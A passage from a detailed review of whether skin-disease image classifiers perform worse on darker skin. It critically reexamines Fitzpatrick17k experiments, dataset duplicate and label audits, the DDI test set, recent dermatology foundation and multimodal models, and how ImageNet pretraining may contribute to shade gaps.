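On the random images, accuracy rose from type I to type V, then dropped 13.4 points for type VI, the largest gap between types. With the types combined into pairs, accuracy would have been about 16% for types I and II and 25% for types V and VI, a gap in favour of darker skin. Groh and colleagues concluded that these four tests showed no systematic pattern across skin types.

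The low score for type VI is based on few images. Groh and colleagues gave no margin of error, so the margins here are this report's estimates. Type VI makes up about 3.8% of the dataset, so the random test set should contain about 147 type VI images. With 15.5% of them correct, the standard error is √(0.155 × 0.845 / 147), or 3.0 points. The 95% margin is therefore about 6 points either way, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 21%. This range includes the scores for types I and II, so the test gives no good evidence that the network was worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The drop from type V to type VI is harder to attribute to chance, as the margin on that difference is about 7.5 points. These calculations treat every image as independent, but the dataset contains many duplicates, so the margins are too narrow.

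Accuracy depended more on the choice of atlas than on skin type. Type I had the highest accuracy on Atlas Dermatologico (40.1%) and the lowest on DermaAmin (6.6%). Part of this drop must come from the training sets, since the network trained on 12,672 images for the first test and only 3,905 for the second. A smaller training set would lower accuracy in general, but it doesn't explain why type I went from the highest accuracy to the lowest. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported a large gap in either direction, depending on the test.

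The network was also a weak classifier. Its accuracy on random images was 20.2%, compared with the 0.9% expected from guessing among 114 conditions, and the right answer was among its top three choices 35.4% of the time. It misclassified every test image for 10 of the conditions. In the simpler task with three categories (benign, malignant and not a growth), it was right 62.4% of the time, while always choosing "not a growth" would have been right about 73% of the time. The weighted sampling probably accounts for some of this shortfall, because it makes a network less likely to favour the largest category. Even so, differences between skin types in a network that is usually wrong may not appear in a more accurate one, such as Du and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-18, which reached 85.1% on the same three categories.

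### Results after training on two skin types

In the other three tests, Groh and colleagues trained the network on two neighbouring skin types and tested it on the remaining four.

| Training images | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I and II (7,755) | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Types III and IV (6,089) | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
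| Types V and VI (2,168) | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

The network became less accurate with each step towards darker skin when trained on light skin, and with each step towards lighter skin when trained on dark skin. When trained on the middle types, it was more accurate on type II than type I, and on type V than type VI. Groh and colleagues concluded that a network is most accurate on skin types similar to those in its training images. They linked this to differences in how diseases look on different skin. Redness from inflammation, for instance, is not equally visible on all skin types.

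When VGG-16 was trained on all skin types and tested on random images, its accuracy was 6.7 points higher for type V than for type III. When it was trained only on types I and II, its accuracy was 5.8 points lower for type V than for type III. The type V images were therefore not simply harder to classify, and removing darker skin from the training set seems to have reversed the order.

The other two tests are less convincing because the skin types ranked in almost the same order by accuracy as in the random test. The only difference is that types I and VI, which were nearly level in the random test, swapped places after training on types III and IV. Accuracy already rose from type I to type IV in the random test, so a similar rise after training on types V and VI could partly reflect which images are easier to classify. But that rise was steeper, with accuracy on type IV 2.9 times that on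 type I, compared with 1.5 times in the random test.

The overall scores of the three networks do not show which skin types make the best training data. The network trained on dark skin had an overall accuracy of 7.7%, compared with 13.8% for the one trained on light skin, but it had less than a third as many training images. The two networks were also tested on different images.

The experiment supports the claim that a network trained on a limited range of skin types can do worse on types outside that range. Researchers who cite it as proof that ImageNet-pretrained networks are less accurate on dark skin overstate its results, because accuracy in the random test was lowest at both ends of the scale and highest for the second-darkest type. The experiment also doesn't show whether ImageNet pretraining contributes to a gap, because Groh and colleagues did not train a comparable network from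 random weights.

### Duplicate images and wrong diagnoses

Groh and colleagues asked a dermatologist to check the diagnoses of 504 randomly chosen images. The dermatologist judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labelled condition, 19.2% might show it but would need further tests, and 6.3% resembled it without being clearly diagnostic. Another 3.4% had the wrong label, and 2.0% fell into an "other" category. A second dermatologist examined the same sample and confirmed the error rate.

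Later work has sometimes used the 3.4% figure too broadly. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) gives it as the dataset's "label error rate" directly after describing how annotators assigned skin types, so readers could easily mistake it for the skin-type error rate, which is far higher. The 3.4% figure is also a narrow measure of diagnostic quality, because nearly a third of the sample did not clearly show the labelled disease.

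The most detailed audit is by Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*. They used software to convert each image into 960 numbers and measured the similarity of all 137 million possible pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, 1,425 pairs had a similarity above 0.95. A reviewer checked them all and confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. Some were exact copies, while others were crops, mirror images, smaller versions or shots of the same scene with and without flash.

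These pairs can also be used to check the labels, since two copies of a photograph should have the same ones. The Fitzpatrick labels differed in 803 of the 1,425 pairs (56%). In 199 pairs they differed by more than one type, and the largest difference was four. The diagnoses differed in 93 pairs. Abhishek and colleagues also found pictures of plants, animals and X-rays in the dataset.

Duplicates can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, the network can get the answer right by recognising the photograph, without having learned anything general about the disease. Groh and colleagues also stopped training at the point where the network did best on the test images and then reported its accuracy on those same images, which can inflate the result too. Abhishek and colleagues confirmed from the published code that training was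 stopped this way. Standard practice is to choose the stopping point with a separate validation set.

Estimates of the number of duplicates vary with the method. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used a fully automatic method to estimate that near-duplicates make up about 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), including Groh, collected 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 medical crowd workers. By their count, 21% of the images are near-duplicates and 4% do not belong in a skin-disease dataset. When three dermatologists checked samples of these verdicts, their majority agreed with the crowd 96% of the time.

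The *CleanPatrick* figure for wrong diagnoses is much less certain. The crowd marked 32% of the images as clearly mislabelled, compared with the original estimate of 3.4%. But the dermatologists agreed with the crowd on only 67% of the images they checked for this problem, and by majority vote they called just 33 of 400 clearly wrong. They also agreed only moderately with each other. The crowd may have rejected many images in which the diagnosis is correct but hard to see. The true error rate is probably well below 32%, though it could easily be higher than 3.4%.

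Some of the errors arose after the atlases published their images. *GIST* (2023), a paper on a different classification method, compared diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k with those on the atlas websites and found images whose labels did not match. Researchers could correct these labels by checking the websites. Errors in the atlases themselves would be harder to fix without biopsy results.

### Results on the cleaned dataset

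Abhishek and colleagues grouped the duplicates into 2,297 clusters. If all the images in a cluster had the same diagnosis and skin type, they kept the largest image. If the labels conflicted, they removed the whole cluster because they could not reliably tell which label was right. They also removed images that did not show skin disease. This left 11,394 images, 31% fewer than before.

They then repeated all seven tests with Groh and colleagues' network design, using separate validation images and averaging three training runs. The table shows the results.

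| Test | Overall, original | Overall, cleaned | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 20.2% | 24.1% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 26.0% |
| Verified images | 26.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Tested on Atlas Dermatologico | 27.4% | 16.6% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Tested on DermaAmin | 11.4% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
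| Trained on types I and II | 13.8% | 14.4% | – | – | 17.2% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Trained on types III and IV | 13.4% | 17.3% | 15.1% | 16.4% | – | – | 25.7% | 18.1% |
| Trained on types V and VI | 7.7% | 12.1% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 20.2% | – | – |

In the random test, type VI moved from the lowest accuracy to the third highest, and the two lightest types, I and II, had the lowest. Abhishek and colleagues report a spread of about 1 point for type VI across their three training runs, but this does not include the uncertainty from having few test images. If type VI still makes up about 3.8% of the images, the new test set has fewer than 90 type VI images, and the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The new result therefore does not show that the network is more accurate on type VI than on types I and II, but it does make the original low score look like a poor basis for any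 claim about very dark skin.

The finding about light-skinned training images held up better. Accuracy was 8.4 points higher for type V than for type III when the network was trained on all types, but 5.0 points lower when it was trained only on types I and II. This reversal appeared in both versions of the dataset, despite the duplicates in the first. The results for the middle types fit the similarity rule less closely than before, because the network trained on types III and IV was now more accurate on type VI than on type II.

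After cleaning, overall accuracy fell in three tests and rose in four, but it is hard to say how much cleaning alone changed it. Removing duplicates should lower inflated scores and leaves fewer images to learn from. Abhishek and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of training settings for each test, which could have raised accuracy. They warn against comparing their overall figures directly with the originals because the training and test images are so different.

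In a more controlled comparison, Gröger and colleagues (2023) tested the same classifiers before and after cleaning the test images, over 100 random splits of the data. One classifier gave each test image the label of the most similar training images, so duplicates helped it directly, and its macro F1 fell by 4.1 points after cleaning. A simple trained head lost only 0.6 points. Groh and colleagues' network also used a small trained head, so duplicates may have inflated its random-test accuracy only slightly. However, Gröger and colleagues' backbone had learned its features from the dermatology images themselves, not from ImageNet.

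The drop in accuracy on the verified images, from 26.7% to 4.7%, needs another explanation. Abhishek and colleagues attribute it to duplicates, noting that cleaning removed 133 of the 348 test images. But they also removed duplicates from the random test, and accuracy there was 24.1%. Accuracy should be higher on the verified images, because a dermatologist chose them as clear examples and the network had more training images in this test. Yet it stayed below 5% with every group of training settings they compared. A mistake in the data or code for this test seems possible, which is one reason not to rely on its scores by skin type. Another is that the scores depend on very few images. The 4.5% for type VI, for example, would result from one correct answer out of 22.

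Cleaning has a drawback for research on skin shade, because it removes a larger share of dark-skin images than light-skin images. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* gives counts for a subset of 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images that dermatologists had labelled in more detail. Removing duplicates with Abhishek and colleagues' list cut the number of type I and II images from 1,524 to 1,176 (23%) and the number of type V and VI images from 424 to 242 (43%). One likely reason is the rule that discards a whole cluster when its skin-type labels conflict. Relabelling those images would keep more of the dark-skin examples, but Abhishek and colleagues judged that it would take too much time and money.

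## Accuracy by skin shade on independent test sets

Classifiers often do much worse on images from a hospital or camera that their training set did not cover. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best entry in the 2019 ISIC competition had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar kinds of image and 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety of real clinics. A change of source can also alter how the skin types rank by accuracy, as it did for the frozen VGG-16 when Groh and colleagues swapped atlases. An external test set, whose images come from a different source than the training images, is therefore a stronger check on a shade gap. Until 2022, no public test set included biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin.

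### Building DDI

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) filled that gap with DDI. Its 656 clinical images come from the records of Stanford's clinics, where staff photograph every biopsied lesion from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone. The lesions date from 2010 to 2020, and a laboratory examined tissue from each one. Two dermatologists assigned the Fitzpatrick types using both the photographs and notes from the patient's visit, which should make the labels more reliable than those based on photographs alone.

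The team matched each lesion on type V or VI skin with one on type I or II skin that had the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and the photos had to come from the same three-year period because phone cameras improved over the decade. When no such lesion existed, the team accepted one with a similar diagnosis from a patient who met most of the criteria. The images of type III and IV skin are an unmatched convenience sample. Photo quality did not differ significantly between the light and dark groups.

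| Fitzpatrick types | Benign | Malignant | Malignant and common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 167 | 74 | 65 |
| V–VI | 159 | 48 | 16 |

The matching gave the light and dark groups almost the same number of cancers, but the types differed. In the light group, 42 of the 49 cancers were common ones (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma), compared with only 16 of the 48 in the dark group. The uncommon cancers in DDI include Kaposi sarcoma, lymphomas of the skin and cancers that had spread to the skin from elsewhere. At most 23 of the 48 cancers in the dark group could have been paired with a cancer of the same diagnosis, because the dark group had only 16 common cancers and the light group had only 7 uncommon ones.

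### Three classifiers on DDI

Daneshjou and colleagues tested how well three classifiers distinguished benign from malignant lesions. ModelDerm, an existing system with an online interface, was trained mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. The team trained the other two classifiers, using the same network design. They trained DeepDerm on clinical and dermoscopic images, and the third network only on the dermoscopic images of HAM10000. Most patients in each of these two training sets were white.

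The table shows the AUROC of each classifier, with 95% intervals for the two matched groups. The last row gives the result for three dermatologists who judged the same photographs.

| | Own test images | All of DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) |
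| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 (0.68–0.81) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

All three classifiers had a lower AUROC on dark skin, by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15. None was clearly better than chance on dark skin, since all three intervals include 0.5.

AUROC fell more when the image source changed than when skin shade did. Even on light skin, it was at least 0.20 lower than on the classifiers' own test images. One likely reason is that every benign lesion in DDI had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy, so the set contains few easy cases. The HAM10000 network was also tested on ordinary photographs after training on magnified ones, though it still had the highest AUROC of the three. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that this is because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in its training set.

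The shade gaps are uncertain because each group has fewer than 50 cancers. The published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.13 on ModelDerm's gap, 0.14 on DeepDerm's and 0.12 on the HAM10000 network's. Only the HAM10000 network's gap is larger than its margin. All three gaps are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than agreement across separate test sets would be, because the classifiers were tested on the same images. An unusually hard set of dark-skin cancers would have lowered all three scores.

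### Missed cancers and the choice of threshold

The differences in sensitivity were much larger. For each classifier, Daneshjou and colleagues used the threshold that had given the best F1 score on its original test images, as a company would set one before selling a product.

| | Sensitivity, I–II | Sensitivity, V–VI | Specificity, I–II | Specificity, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
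| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| HAM10000 network | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |
| Three dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 60% | 79% |

DeepDerm detected 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of the 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 20 of those on light skin and 6 of those on dark skin. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.000006 for DeepDerm and p = 0.0025 for ModelDerm).

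Both classifiers also produced fewer false positives on dark skin. DeepDerm classified about 64% of the light-skin images as malignant and about 30% of the dark-skin ones, although cancer was nearly equally common in both groups. Part of its 46-point sensitivity gap therefore reflects a general tendency to give dark-skin images lower scores. Balanced accuracy was only about 8 points lower on dark skin for each classifier.

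The sensitivity gap still matters in practice, because a lower rate of false alarms does not help a patient whose cancer is missed. Lowering the threshold for dark skin would reduce the number of missed cancers, but it could not help a classifier distinguish malignant from benign lesions, so a gap in AUROC needs a different fix. DeepDerm had an AUROC of 0.50 on dark skin and could not distinguish the two at any threshold.

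The HAM10000 network had the best AUROC of the three, but its threshold transferred badly, and it classified almost every image as benign. Because it detected only one cancer on light skin and three on dark skin, its 4-point sensitivity gap in favour of dark skin means very little.

Sensitivity did not always fall steadily from light to dark skin. ModelDerm's overall sensitivity of 36% implies that it caught about 48% of the cancers on types III and IV, more than on types I and II. That would fit its training on Asian as well as white patients, but the type III and IV group was not matched to the others and had a different mix of lesions.

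### Rare cancers and the dermatologists' results

Daneshjou and colleagues repeated the test without the uncommon diseases. The gap between light and dark skin hardly changed for DeepDerm (AUROC 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark skin) or the HAM10000 network (0.75 and 0.62). ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 and 0.70).

The paper links ModelDerm's result to the greater variety of skin in its training images, which may be right but doesn't explain ModelDerm's gap on the full set. The dermatologists' results followed the same pattern. Their AUROC was 0.13 lower on dark skin when the test included every disease, and almost equal (0.80 and 0.81) when it included only common ones. The uncommon cancers in the dark-skin group were probably hard for both dermatologists and classifiers, which would account for some of the gap on the full set.

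The smaller test includes only 16 cancers on dark skin, too few to measure the remaining gaps precisely. The margin of error on each classifier's gap is about 0.16 or 0.17, so a true gap of 0.10 could easily go undetected, and the gaps that remained for DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network could be due to chance. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), which separates disease mix from skin shade in more detail, also finds a small shade effect on DDI.

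The dermatologists had 5, 9 and 27 years of experience and saw only the photographs. By majority vote, they caught 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives the sensitivities as 0.72 and 0.59, but those numbers match the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, and the reported p-value fits the table. On common diseases alone, they caught 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% (10 of 16) on dark skin.

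Many dermatology datasets use diagnoses that dermatologists made from photographs. If those dermatologists miss more cancers on dark skin, the dataset will contain more dark-skin cancers labeled benign, and a network trained on it will learn the same mistake. A test set labeled the same way would hide the problem, because the network's errors would count as correct answers.

### Fine-tuning on DDI

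Daneshjou and colleagues next fine-tuned every layer of DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on part of DDI. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing, and repeated the process with 20 random splits. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights.

| AUROC | Types I–II, before | Types V–VI, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, after |
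|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap closed because scores on dark skin rose rather than because scores on light skin fell. About 390 training images were enough to close it, which is encouraging for hospitals that can collect only small datasets. Both networks also scored higher on dark skin than the dermatologists, who scored 0.62.

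But after fine-tuning, DDI was no longer an external test set. The training and test images came from the same clinics, followed the same photographic routine and had the same unusual mix of cancers, so the networks could learn what uncommon cancers on dark skin look like in this collection. The dermatologists hadn't trained on DDI images. Each test split also had only about 10 cancers on dark skin, and the 20 splits weren't independent tests because they all drew on the same 656 images. The experiment shows that the original networks could learn to classify these dark-skin images, but it is still unknown whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

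The team also retrained DeepDerm, without adding DDI images, using three methods meant to make a network perform evenly across groups. None helped, and AUROC on types V and VI stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. The groups were combinations of data source and diagnosis, not skin shades, so these results are only weak evidence about methods that use shade labels directly.

### Why an earlier dermoscopic study found no gap

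In 2019, Kinyanjui and colleagues, whose ITA method many later studies adopted, looked for a link between skin shade and accuracy and found none. They fine-tuned DenseNet201, an ImageNet-pretrained network, on 80% of the 10,015 dermoscopic images in the 2018 ISIC training set, keeping its earliest layers frozen. The network correctly classified 86.9% of the remaining images into seven diagnoses.

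They then sorted the test images into eight ITA groups and fitted a straight line to the groups' accuracies. The slope was zero to three decimal places, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. Over the 45 degrees between their darkest and lightest cut-offs, that interval is consistent with a difference of up to about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

Kinyanjui and colleagues did the same with 4,467 clinical images of 136 diseases, on which the network was 60.4% accurate. The slope was −0.002 per degree, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.001. They describe this as no particular trend, but the interval excludes zero. Taken literally, the slope means accuracy was about 9 points higher at the dark end of the range than at the light end.

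The dermoscopic result seems to conflict with DDI, and the training data can't explain the difference. The 2018 ISIC training set is HAM10000, so DenseNet201 and Daneshjou and colleagues' third network were trained on the same collection. The dermoscopic study found no slope across skin shades and the DDI study found an AUROC gap of 0.15, mainly because they tested similar networks on different tasks.

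The tests differ most in how much dark skin they contained. DDI has 207 images of types V and VI. In HAM10000, most images have an ITA between 34.5° and 48°, which is light skin. Kalb and colleagues found only eight possibly darker images, and a random fifth of the dataset would contain one or two of them. Kinyanjui and colleagues' line therefore runs mostly through shades of light skin, and its dark end probably depends on dim photographs. They said they needed more varied data before drawing a conclusion.

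Their test images also came from the same collection as their training images. A network can do well on all skin shades when the cameras, lighting and diseases match those in its training images, then do worse on some shades than others when all of these change at once. *Fairness of Classifiers Across Skin Tones in Dermatology*, the published version of the study by Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, came closer to an external test. The network's balanced accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.0% on the competition's official test set, which included images from other hospitals. But the team had no access to those images, so they could not calculate accuracy for each skin shade.

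The two studies also used different measures. Kinyanjui and colleagues reported accuracy over seven diagnoses, and most of the images show harmless moles, so a sensitivity gap like the one on DDI might barely affect the overall accuracy.

### A pooled estimate from six studies

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, December 2025), a review that combines results from several classifiers, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a difference of −0.07 (p < 0.01). The review covers 18 studies and more than 70,000 images, but only six of the studies give results by skin shade. Those results are not very alike, so the pooled figures may be less dependable than the review's size suggests.

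| Study | Images | How the review describes its skin-shade data |
|---|---|---|
| Daneshjou 2022 | Clinical | Fitzpatrick types |
| Menzies 2023 | Smartphone and clinical | Reported |
| Heinlein 2024 | Dermoscopic | Partial, by proxy |
| Walker 2025 | Clinical | Reported |
| Chiou 2025 | Clinical | By proxy |
| Tschandl 2020 | Clinical and dermoscopic | Reported |

A proxy could be a description such as "dark skin" or, under the review's rules, the usual skin types of the study's country. Comparisons based on the second kind would reflect differences between countries in cameras, clinics and patients more than differences in skin shade. The classifiers also differ, and one combines images with sound.

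The review's entry for DDI does not match the original paper. Tjiu and Lu list a ResNet-50 tested on 1,850 images with an AUROC of 0.90, but Daneshjou and colleagues tested three other classifiers on 656 images and reported AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.67. They also compared skin types I and II with V and VI and kept III and IV as a separate group, so their published results can't be divided into I–III and IV–VI as the pooled comparison requires.

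Another of the six entries, the 2020 study by Tschandl, raises a similar problem. The review reports pooling only studies with an AUROC for each shade group, but its own table of available data lists this study as reporting accuracy only. The review gives no source for the study's AUROCs by skin shade. Its main check on the results, leaving out one study at a time, covered the overall AUROC but not the difference between shades.

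The direction of the pooled result agrees with DDI and may well be right, but its size is much less trustworthy. Correcting the DDI entry could increase or decrease it, since the AUROCs would fall in both groups and the DDI gap was larger than 0.07 for all three classifiers. Tjiu and Lu also attribute the difference largely to a shortage of dark skin in training data, but a pooled comparison of finished classifiers can't show what caused their errors.

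### Phone apps

Consumer apps need this kind of test most, because people may use them without a doctor to catch mistakes. Tjiu and Lu found a pooled AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone and consumer use. These figures may share the problems of the shade comparison, and the settings also differ in diseases and devices. A drop outside specialist clinics is still plausible, because people take photographs at home with uneven light and poor focus.

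There is very little evidence on whether the drop is larger for dark skin. At least five of the 18 studies tested a phone or online app, but the review lists an analysis by skin shade for only one of these. Two of the others had 45 and 95 test images, which would include too few cancers on dark skin to measure sensitivity even if every shade label were correct.

### Dermatology foundation models

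The networks in the DDI study are several years old. Newer systems are trained on far more skin images, which could reduce an accuracy gap between skin shades if enough of those images show dark skin. For three recent models, the available results by skin shade come from the models' own developers, who chose the test images, the metrics and the models used for comparison.

In *DermINO*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained a dermatology foundation model on 432,776 images, more than half of them from a hospital in Beijing. They froze the backbone, trained a simple head to sort Fitzpatrick17k images into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic, and calculated AUROC for each Fitzpatrick type. They describe the results as stable across all six types but show them in a chart without stating the values, so it is hard to tell how large a difference they would still call stable.

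The test was not external, either, because Xu and colleagues tested DermINO on half of Fitzpatrick17k and included the other half in its pretraining data. They kept all 16,577 images, including duplicates, so the pretraining data probably contained copies of some test images. The pretraining data also included half of DDI. Xu and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their results, writing that fairness across skin tones "has not yet been systematically assessed".

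According to Xu and colleagues, PanDerm, which is in the same chart, did relatively well on types III and IV even though its training data lacked Asian and darker-skinned patients. If so, a backbone may not need many examples of a skin shade to produce useful features for it. But this comparison used a head trained on thousands of Fitzpatrick17k images of every type, which may have made up for the gap in PanDerm's training data. The comparison also doesn't show how PanDerm does on types V and VI in an external test.

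*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy percentages for SkinGPT-R1, a multimodal language model that takes an image and writes a diagnosis with its reasons. The model learned some of its visual features from PanDerm, and its training data included 8,220 images from a collection of skin disease on black skin. Shen and colleagues compared it with MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,333 Fitzpatrick17k images of the ten most common diseases.

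| Accuracy | Type V | Type VI | Lowest of the six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinGPT-R1 | 55.0% | 54.9% | 41.4% (type I) |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 30.9% | 28.1% | 28.1% (type VI) |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 26.0% | – |

SkinGPT-R1 was far more accurate on dark skin than the other two models, but it scored 13.6 points lower on type I, the lightest skin type, than on type V. Shen and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that the model corrects a bias, though its lower accuracy on very light skin is arguably a bias too.

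The frozen VGG-16 also did better on type V than on type I, perhaps partly because the type I images in Fitzpatrick17k are harder. Image difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because MedGemma did worst on type VI with the same images. The models' training probably matters too. If the 8,220 extra images overlap with Fitzpatrick17k, the overlap would also inflate SkinGPT-R1's scores on dark skin.

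On DDI, SkinGPT-R1's accuracy in its worst skin-type group was 7.1%, compared with 1.4% for LLaVA-Med, an older medical model. Shen and colleagues correctly call this a five-fold improvement, but each group has 207 to 241 images, so the gain is from 3 correct answers to about 15 to 17. A model with 7.1% accuracy in any group is not ready to diagnose patients in that group.

In *DermoGPT* (January 2026), Ru, Yan and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 654 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model performs evenly across skin types. They gave each model a single score, where higher is fairer. They also asked the models to choose the right diagnosis for DDI images from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for their own model, DermoGPT, some of the other models and a group of dermatologists.

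| | Fairness score | Correct on DDI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.3 | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1 | 58.5% |
| Dermatologists | 94.0 | 86.0% |
| DermoGPT | 93.9 | 63.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 92.4 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 59.1% |

The fairness score depends little on how accurate a model is. Nemotron-Nano scored nearly as high as the dermatologists but answered fewer than half as many DDI questions correctly. Ru and colleagues credit DermoGPT with minimising disparities because it scored 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two general-purpose models scored slightly higher than DermoGPT. The score also doesn't show which skin types a model got wrong more often. The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these rankings are out of date.

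## What a classifier inherits from its pretrained backbone

The backbone of a skin-image classifier has usually learned its features from other images, most often ImageNet, before it is trained on skin disease. Those earlier images could therefore contribute to a performance gap between skin shades. The features might omit detail that matters on some shades, link skin shade to a category from the old task, or represent some people poorly because their skin shade was rare in the pretraining images. Experiments with objects and faces show that classifiers can inherit such problems, and that well-chosen fine-tuning images often correct them. There is less evidence on skin disease, and no published experiment appears to show that ImageNet causes the gap.

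### Detail missing from the features

A classifier's head receives only the features its backbone produces, so if a malignant lesion and a benign one have the same features, the head must give them the same score. If the backbone is frozen, training on more images can't help, because the two lesions will still have the same features.

An invented example shows how this could happen on dark skin. Suppose a filter measures the difference in brightness across the edge of a lesion and subtracts 10 from it. Networks such as VGG-16 then replace any negative result with zero. On light skin, a benign lesion with a difference of 20 and a malignant one with a difference of 35 give outputs of 10 and 25. If the same lesions on dark skin differ from their surroundings by only 5 and 9, both outputs are 0. Fine-tuning could reduce the amount subtracted from 10 to 3, which would give outputs of 2 and 6,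 but a new head on a frozen backbone could not tell the two lesions apart from this filter's output.

Real backbones have hundreds of filters, so they are unlikely to lose the difference completely. More likely, the difference survives but is small, and the head needs more dark-skin images to learn to use it. Researchers can check for missing detail by training a head only on dark-skin images and testing it on other dark-skin images. If the head does well, the features contain enough detail for the task.

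### Associations learned in pretraining

A network can also learn to treat skin shade as a clue to something else. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, found an example in ImageNet's "basketball" category. They altered pictures in small steps designed to change a network's answer. They counted a picture as typical of the category if the network still classified it correctly after ten steps, and as atypical if the network misclassified it after one.

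| | At least one Black person | At least one White person |
|---|---|---|
| All basketball training images | 53% | 55% |
| Typical images | 78% | 44% |
| Atypical images | 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar internet photographs in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. The pairs are only suggestive evidence, because photographs of different people never match exactly, but they agree with the table. One explanation Stock and Cisse offer is that Black people are more common in basketball pictures than in ImageNet's other categories, which would make dark skin a useful clue even though the basketball category is balanced.

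A head that diagnoses skin disease has none of ImageNet's categories, such as basketball, but it can still use any backbone feature that varies with skin shade. In Fitzpatrick17k, malignant growths are more common among images of type II (light) skin than type V (dark) skin. A head trained on this dataset could slightly reduce its training errors by lowering the malignant score whenever such a feature indicates dark skin, but it would then miss more cancers on dark skin. The harmful association comes from the skin dataset, and the backbone only makes shade easy for the head to use.

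ImageNet features contain some information about a person's age, ethnicity and gender. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features that common ImageNet networks produce for face photographs. The features separated age groups more clearly than ethnicities or genders.

Such findings need careful reading because untrained networks can show associations too. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) reports a link between skin tone and pleasantness in the earliest layers of every network it examines, and similar effects in networks with random weights. The paper attributes this to brightness, since its pictures of light skin and of pleasant things have brighter pixels than its pictures of dark skin and of unpleasant things. The link may therefore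 not reflect anything the networks learned about people.

### How often ImageNet shows dark skin

Training reduces the average error over all images. If only 6% of the pictures of people in a dataset show someone with dark skin, features that help with those pictures alone do little to reduce that average. The features the network learns may then work less well on dark skin.

The 6% is close to the real figure for one part of ImageNet. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), ImageNet researchers took 100 random images from each of 139 categories of person. At least two online workers per image judged whether the people in it had light, medium or dark skin, three broad groups based on ITA. On average, workers marked 6.2% of a category's images as showing dark skin. The share was 66.4% for "rapper", 34.5% for "basketball player" and 51.9% for "first lady", a category made up mostly of photographs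 of Michelle Obama. The basketball figure fits Stock and Cisse's explanation, because dark skin was 5.6 times as common in that category as in the average one, making it a strong clue to the label.

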